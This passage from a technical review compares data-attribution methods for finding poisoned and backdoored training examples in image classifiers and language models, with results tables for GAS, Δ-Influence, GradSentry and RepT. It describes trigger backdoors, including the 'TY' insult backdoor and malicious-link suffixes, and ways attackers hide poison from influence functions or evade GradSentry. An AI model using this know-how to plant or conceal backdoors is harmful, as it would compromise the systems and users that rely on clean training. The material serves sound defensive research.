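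Removing larger groups does not always solve this. In the test by Li and colleagues with 20% wrong labels, removing the 1% of images that LiSSA ranked highest with the logit as the behaviour measure lowered test accuracy by 1.6 points, although 99.5% of the removed labels were wrong. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the 1.7 points for a random 10%. Shifts of this size probably come from retraining itself. The 3.2-point gain from removing the 10% that TracIn ranked highest is therefore more convincing than its 1.1-point gain with the loss as the measure.

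In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2026) include the randomness of training in the definition of influence. They imagine an observer who sees a model's behaviour on a query and has to judge whether training included a certain group of examples. The easier this is to judge correctly, the more influential the group is. As the number of training steps grows, the difficulty approaches that of telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by $\mu$, so $\mu$ serves as the score. With a 5% false alarm rate, the observer would detect the group's inclusion 26% of the time at $\mu = 1$ and 91% of the time at $\mu = 3$.

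*f-INE* estimates $\mu$ from a single run by comparing gradient similarities for random batches with and without the group. It scored 0.938 on a measure of consistency between random seeds, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. Since *f-INE* also relies on gradients, much of the other methods' instability seems to come from how they use gradients.

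### Removing many examples at once

Retraining without a whole group of examples avoids the problem of tiny individual effects, but influence functions usually underestimate the group's effect. They predict it by adding up individual effects, all computed with the same Hessian, but removing examples also removes their contribution to the curvature, which lets the model's parameters change more.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects each example's estimate by computing the Hessian without that example. In logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing the estimate by $1-h_i$, where the leverage $h_i$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from the example itself. In Hampel's ten sleep differences, each observation has a leverage of 0.1, so the predicted shift from removing the largest one changes from −0.302 to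 −0.302/0.9, or −0.336, which is exactly right.

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from several image, text and sound classification tasks. Every task used logistic regression on either word counts or features from fixed models. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, especially when the number of features was close to or above the number of examples. The rescaled version's predictions were usually close to the actual effect.

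The underestimate often does not change the ranking, because it divides every score by about the same number. But on a task with pictures of cats and dogs, groups with larger predicted effects sometimes had smaller actual effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins also show that an attacker can exploit the underestimate to hide poison from influence functions.

Rescaling does not solve the problem of near-copies. In the toy calculation with 250 poisoned examples, each has a leverage of 1/260, so rescaling increases its score by only 0.4%. The 250 corrected scores are all exact, but they add up to only a small fraction of the group's combined effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove an accuracy guarantee that requires the group to be small relative to the overlap between its members' curvature. In this example, the guarantee covers at most 129 removals.

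A single Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the entire group, gives the combined effect exactly in this example, but it works only for a group the auditor has already identified. There are more than $10^{400}$ ways to choose 250 examples from 5,000, and adding up individual scores is attractive because it avoids searching through them.

### Which failures better estimates could repair

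More accurate methods could correct errors that come from assuming the wrong optimiser, approximating the inverse Hessian crudely, or ignoring how curvature changes when examples are removed. They should help most when poisoned examples have few near-copies, because removing one then makes a measurable difference. They could also better predict whether removing a suspected group of examples would stop the attack.

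They could not make the effect of leaving out one example large when hundreds of examples teach the same backdoor. They also could not remove the chance differences between training runs or fix a poorly chosen behaviour measure, such as the response loss in the science-question backdoor.

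## Scoring methods designed to detect poison

Several scoring methods are designed to find poisoned examples that standard attribution misses. Each changes a possible cause of the failure, such as the length of the gradients, the choice of query or the use of parameter gradients. If the change restores detection, that cause was probably part of the problem. Rescaling the gradients worked well on classifiers, but similar rescaling did little to detect backdoors in language models. Representation Gradient Tracing, which replaces parameter gradients with activations, found almost all the poison in its tests, but the prompts alone were enough to identify it.

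### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd blamed short gradients for the failure to find handwritten zeros among photographs of frogs and airplanes. Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length before using it. Applied to TracIn with checkpoints, this gives a score they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\text{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\!\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\big).$$

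The table gives the AUPRC for finding the zeros, averaged over 30 trained networks. Chance is about 0.015.

| Method | Original | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn, only the steps that used each example | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracIn, all examples at every checkpoint | 0.309 | 0.977 |

Every method improved, so gradient length was clearly part of the problem. Influence functions, which use only the final model, still performed far worse than GAS, so the checkpoints also mattered a great deal.

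Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a version that rescales each layer's gradient separately. In one of their image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could outweigh the layers in between.

They then tried four published attacks. Starting from one misclassified input, they removed the training examples with unusually high scores, retrained the model, and repeated until it no longer gave that input the planted label. The table shows what GAS removed.

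| Attack | Poisoned examples | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise makes a spoken digit register as the next one | 300, with 3,000 clean | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Altered pixels or added noise change an image's class | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Reworded sentences change the sentiment of a chosen phrase | 50, with 67,349 clean | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Altered images with correct labels change one image's class | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

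The procedure runs until the attack fails on the chosen input, so the results on other inputs are more informative. The speech attack's overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

In the image backdoor, some poisoned images differ from an ordinary photograph by a single pixel. GAS removed about 131 of the 150 poisoned images and only about 49 clean ones, so close similarity between inputs does not in itself prevent gradients from distinguishing poisoned images from clean ones.

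But GAS is nearly the same as LESS, which also adds up cosines weighted by learning rate, and LESS did little better than chance on the "TY" backdoor. Short gradients therefore can't be the whole explanation for language models. A classifier outputs only one label, so it avoids token dilution, which rescaling the whole gradient does not fix. GAS might still do better than LESS did, since LESS may have used only late checkpoints in those tests.

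### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, a different group from the one behind the "TY" backdoor, kept the training gradients as they were and changed the query. They start with one misclassified image and its wrong label, and proceed as follows:

1. Score every training example against this query, using influence functions with EK-FAC.
2. Make several altered copies of the query. Each gets a random label and a change such as blurring, rotation or a shift in colour.
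3. Score every training example against each copy, and subtract its original score.
4. Flag an example if its score falls by more than a set amount for nearly all the copies.

If $S(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, the change for an altered query $q'$ is

$$S(z,q') - S(z,q) = \big(\nabla L(q') - \nabla L(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The paper's own formula puts a minus sign in front of $S$, which would make the scores of poisoned examples rise instead of fall.

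The method is more like a contrast between two answers than its description suggests. When only the label changes, from the planted label $y$ to a random label $y'$, the difference between the two losses is the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $y'$. The change in score is therefore the influence on the margin between the two labels.

The paper calls the fall in score "influence collapse", but the original influence is often small. If a model choosing between two labels gives the planted one a probability of 0.999, the query's original error signal is tiny. With the other label, the signal is about a thousand times as long and points the opposite way, so almost all of the change in score comes from the altered query. Switching the label can help only when there are more than two labels, because with two, both gradients lie along the same line and the ranking stays the same.

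The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, the patch attack poisoned 350 images and the others poisoned 125 each. The frequency trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and the patch is in one corner. Witches' Brew alters images slightly but keeps their correct labels.

| Data and attack | EK-FAC: poison found | EK-FAC: precision | EK-FAC: AUROC | Δ-Influence: poison found | Δ-Influence: precision | Δ-Influence: AUROC |
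|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 0.89 | 100% | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 0.57 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 0.87 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 0.94 | 100% | 2.9% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 0.68 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 0.71 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 0.82 |

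Retraining without the images Δ-Influence flagged cut the success rate to below 5% for all six attacks, while the next best methods did so for three. Its precision was still low. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, it flagged roughly 3,800 images to catch the 500 poisoned ones.

Changing only the labels found most of the poison, much more than changing only the images did. Changing the images as well as the labels mainly reduced false alarms. For the patch on CIFAR-100, it raised precision from 3.1% to 37.3%.

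Some of the gain also comes from requiring many scores to agree. On Imagenette, a set of larger images, averaging EK-FAC's scores over ten misclassified queries gave a precision of 26.6% against the patch attack. Requiring agreement across the same ten queries raised precision to 48.9%, close to the 49.0% that Δ-Influence achieved with one query.

The defence succeeded against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 even though its AUROC was below chance. Li and colleagues explain that only a few of the poisoned images do the damage. Removing the flagged images stopped the attack, while removing only the unflagged poison, 80.6% of the total, left it fully effective. However, only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. The flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images and the comparison set contained none, so the test doesn't show that the flagged poison alone was responsible.

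All these tests used image classifiers. For a language model, the equivalent would be to change the answer or remove the trigger. In the science-question backdoor, replacing the planted answer with the correct one almost reversed TracIn's ranking, so the fall in score that Δ-Influence relies on can also occur in a language model.

### Verified unsafe examples as queries

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) start from the problem of dilution, which they consider especially serious when the query is a long harmful response.

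A safety classifier screens the training set and picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples, which people then check. The confirmed examples replace the model's own long responses as queries for a score much like LESS.

The training sets for the first test combined 41,573 ordinary conversations with either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat or 65 from XSTest-response. Each set also included more than 100 unsafe requests with safe answers. The method's AUPRC was up to 7.5% better than the best existing detectors'. A separate test on gender bias, where the responses were short, used the model's own outputs as queries, and the method improved on existing detectors by up to 44.1%.

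This is weak evidence for dilution, because the confirmed examples are also whole responses and the score still combines all their tokens. They may make good queries simply because they come from the same collection as the remaining poison. Jiao and colleagues found that LESS could fall from a perfect score to chance when the model's own answers replaced answers from the collection.

The method also needs a classifier that can already recognise some of the poison. A safety classifier can do this for harmful requests, but it isn't designed to flag a wrong answer about a mug and a gorilla.

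### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients without any query. Before fine-tuning begins, it measures how many directions each example's gradient spreads over.

For each example, they compute the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns hidden activations into logits, and keep an eighth of its rows and columns. They then find the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, which give the gradient's strength along its main directions. With $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_k \sigma_k$, the score is the normalised entropy

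$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is equally strong in all 16. GradSentry removes examples that score above a threshold, which it places in the dip between the low and high scores. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores higher because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger from it.

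GradSentry was tested with Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of each training set poisoned. The four kinds of trigger were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite in the style of the Bible. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset, and the attacks never succeeded after filtering. The reported scores imply a precision of about 95% or more on three datasets, and of 54% to 58% on the fourth, WebQA.

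These results may largely reflect response length. Every attack adds the same suffix to the answer, telling the reader to click a malicious link, so poisoned answers are longer than the originals. As Zhao and colleagues show, the output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per response token:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t h_t^\top.$$

Here $s_t$ is the error signal and $h_t$ the hidden activation for response token $t$. Each token contributes a rank-one term, so an eight-token answer can have at most eight non-zero singular values. Its score therefore can't exceed $\log 8/\log 16 = 0.75$, regardless of its content. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the best thresholds were between 0.755 and 0.758. Any answer of eight tokens or fewer would pass as clean, and many trivia answers are just a name.

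Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack to evade GradSentry. The attack adds harmless sentences to the prompt and keeps part of the correct answer, but the answer still ends with the suffix, so the result doesn't rule out length as the explanation. Comparing the poisoned answers with clean answers of the same length would be a better test.

GradSentry's results also depended on which weights' gradients it used. With the best possible threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.9% for the output layer and at most 66.6% for the LoRA matrices tested. A simple explanation is that the LoRA matrices had rank 4, so their gradients have at most four non-zero singular values and the scores GradSentry gives them can't exceed 0.5. GradSentry measures how many directions a gradient uses, and that number can vary little here, even if the directions themselves would identify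 the poison.

### Representation Gradient Tracing

Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the backdoor, found the "TY" poison almost perfectly. It describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the fine-tuned model. The first, $H$, is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which can summarise everything before it. The second, $g$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first response token. It shows how that hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely.

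RepT joins the two vectors end to end and compares training examples with the query by cosine:

$$\text{RepT}(z,q) = \frac{H_z^\top H_q + g_z^\top g_q}{\sqrt{\lVert H_z\rVert^2 + \lVert g_z\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert H_q\rVert^2 + \lVert g_q\rVert^2}}.$$

To choose the layer, Li and colleagues run a small set of examples through the model and measure how similar each layer's hidden states are to the previous layer's. They pick the layer where this similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum. The choice made little difference for harmful examples, although early layers did slightly worse. For false facts, layers with low similarity to their neighbours did best.

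For each of the three models, at least 99.7% of RepT's top 250 examples for the "TY" backdoor were poisoned. The figure for harmful examples was at least 96.6%. In the false-facts test, between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 examples were false. RepT also used less storage than LESS, at 14 kilobytes per example on Llama-2-7B.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of RepT on the harmful-data task. The two vectors together worked better than either alone. Combining the vectors of all tokens made the results worse, which fits the idea that averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. RepT also worked well with a plain dot product, so its success doesn't depend on cosine similarity.

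They did not repeat this test on the backdoor, so it is unclear which vector found the "TY" examples. The hidden state is more likely, because every poisoned prompt began with "TY" and no clean prompt did, so a trace of the trigger at the end of the prompt would be enough to tell them apart. The insult doesn't always come first in the response, and in one example it follows "Based on the provided input". At the last layer, the hidden state of the first response token affects only the prediction of the next token, so its gradient would contain no information about an insult several words later. At earlier layers the gradient could contain this information, because later tokens can draw on the hidden state through attention.

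The gradient may also have very little effect on the cosine, because the published formula doesn't rescale the hidden state and the gradient to equal length. If the hidden states have length 50 and the gradients length 0.5, the gradients can contribute at most 0.01% of the score. However, the test on harmful data indicates that the gradient made some difference in that case.

### Are activations better than parameter gradients?

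RepT did much better than the gradient-based methods, but that may not mean activations are the better tool in general. In all of its tests, the prompts were enough to identify the poison. The poisoned prompts contained the trigger, made a dangerous request, or asked about silver or Canada, while the clean examples came from a general collection. RepT could have ranked the poison first without taking the responses into account.

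Benign-trigger examples remove this shortcut. When Li and colleagues included them in the science-question backdoor in 2026, plain representation similarity on Qwen3-8B put about twice as many of them in its top 500 as a random ranking would. The excess was smaller on the other two models, where benign-trigger examples made up 13.6% (Gemma-2) and 15.3% (Llama-3.1) of the top 500. Removing the note from the query lowered the AUPRC on Qwen3-8B from 0.492 to 0.075, which is below chance. Changing the query's answer made no difference, because the method compares only prompts. TracIn, which uses parameter gradients, did much better on the same model once the behaviour measure was the answer letter.

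That test did not include RepT, which uses some information about the response. RepT would probably still do poorly, because every response begins with "Explanation" and the wrong letter comes at the end. At the last layer, the gradient at the first response token would not reflect that letter, so RepT would depend on the hidden state of the prompt, much as plain representation similarity does. Taking the gradient at the answer letter might help, but the auditor would have to know which token is wrong.

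RepT could also have a problem because it adds the similarities of its two vectors instead of multiplying them. Li and colleagues multiplied representation similarity by error and behaviour signals, which made it very good at finding wrong letters. Suppose a poisoned example and its benign-trigger twin both have a prompt similarity of 0.9 to the query, and their answer similarities are 1 and −1. Multiplying gives scores of 0.9 and −0.9. Adding gives 0.91 and 0.89 if the answer similarity has a weight of only 0.01, and clean examples with a slightly different prompt similarity could easily fall between those scores.

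Other comparisons favour gradients. In the GradSentry tests, a method that clusters hidden states also found nearly all the poison, but it wrongly flagged many more clean examples, with F1 scores between 31% and 71%. GradSentry scored between 70% and 99.9%, though response length may have helped it. Renormalised representer points, which compare last-layer activations and keep only the sign of the error signal, had an AUPRC of 0.778 in the test with handwritten zeros. That was well above the score for renormalised influence functions, but below GAS's 0.977.

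A simple test of what RepT detects would be to add examples to the "TY" set that begin with the trigger but have ordinary, polite responses. If RepT ranked them as highly as the poisoned examples, its perfect score would mostly come from detecting the trigger.
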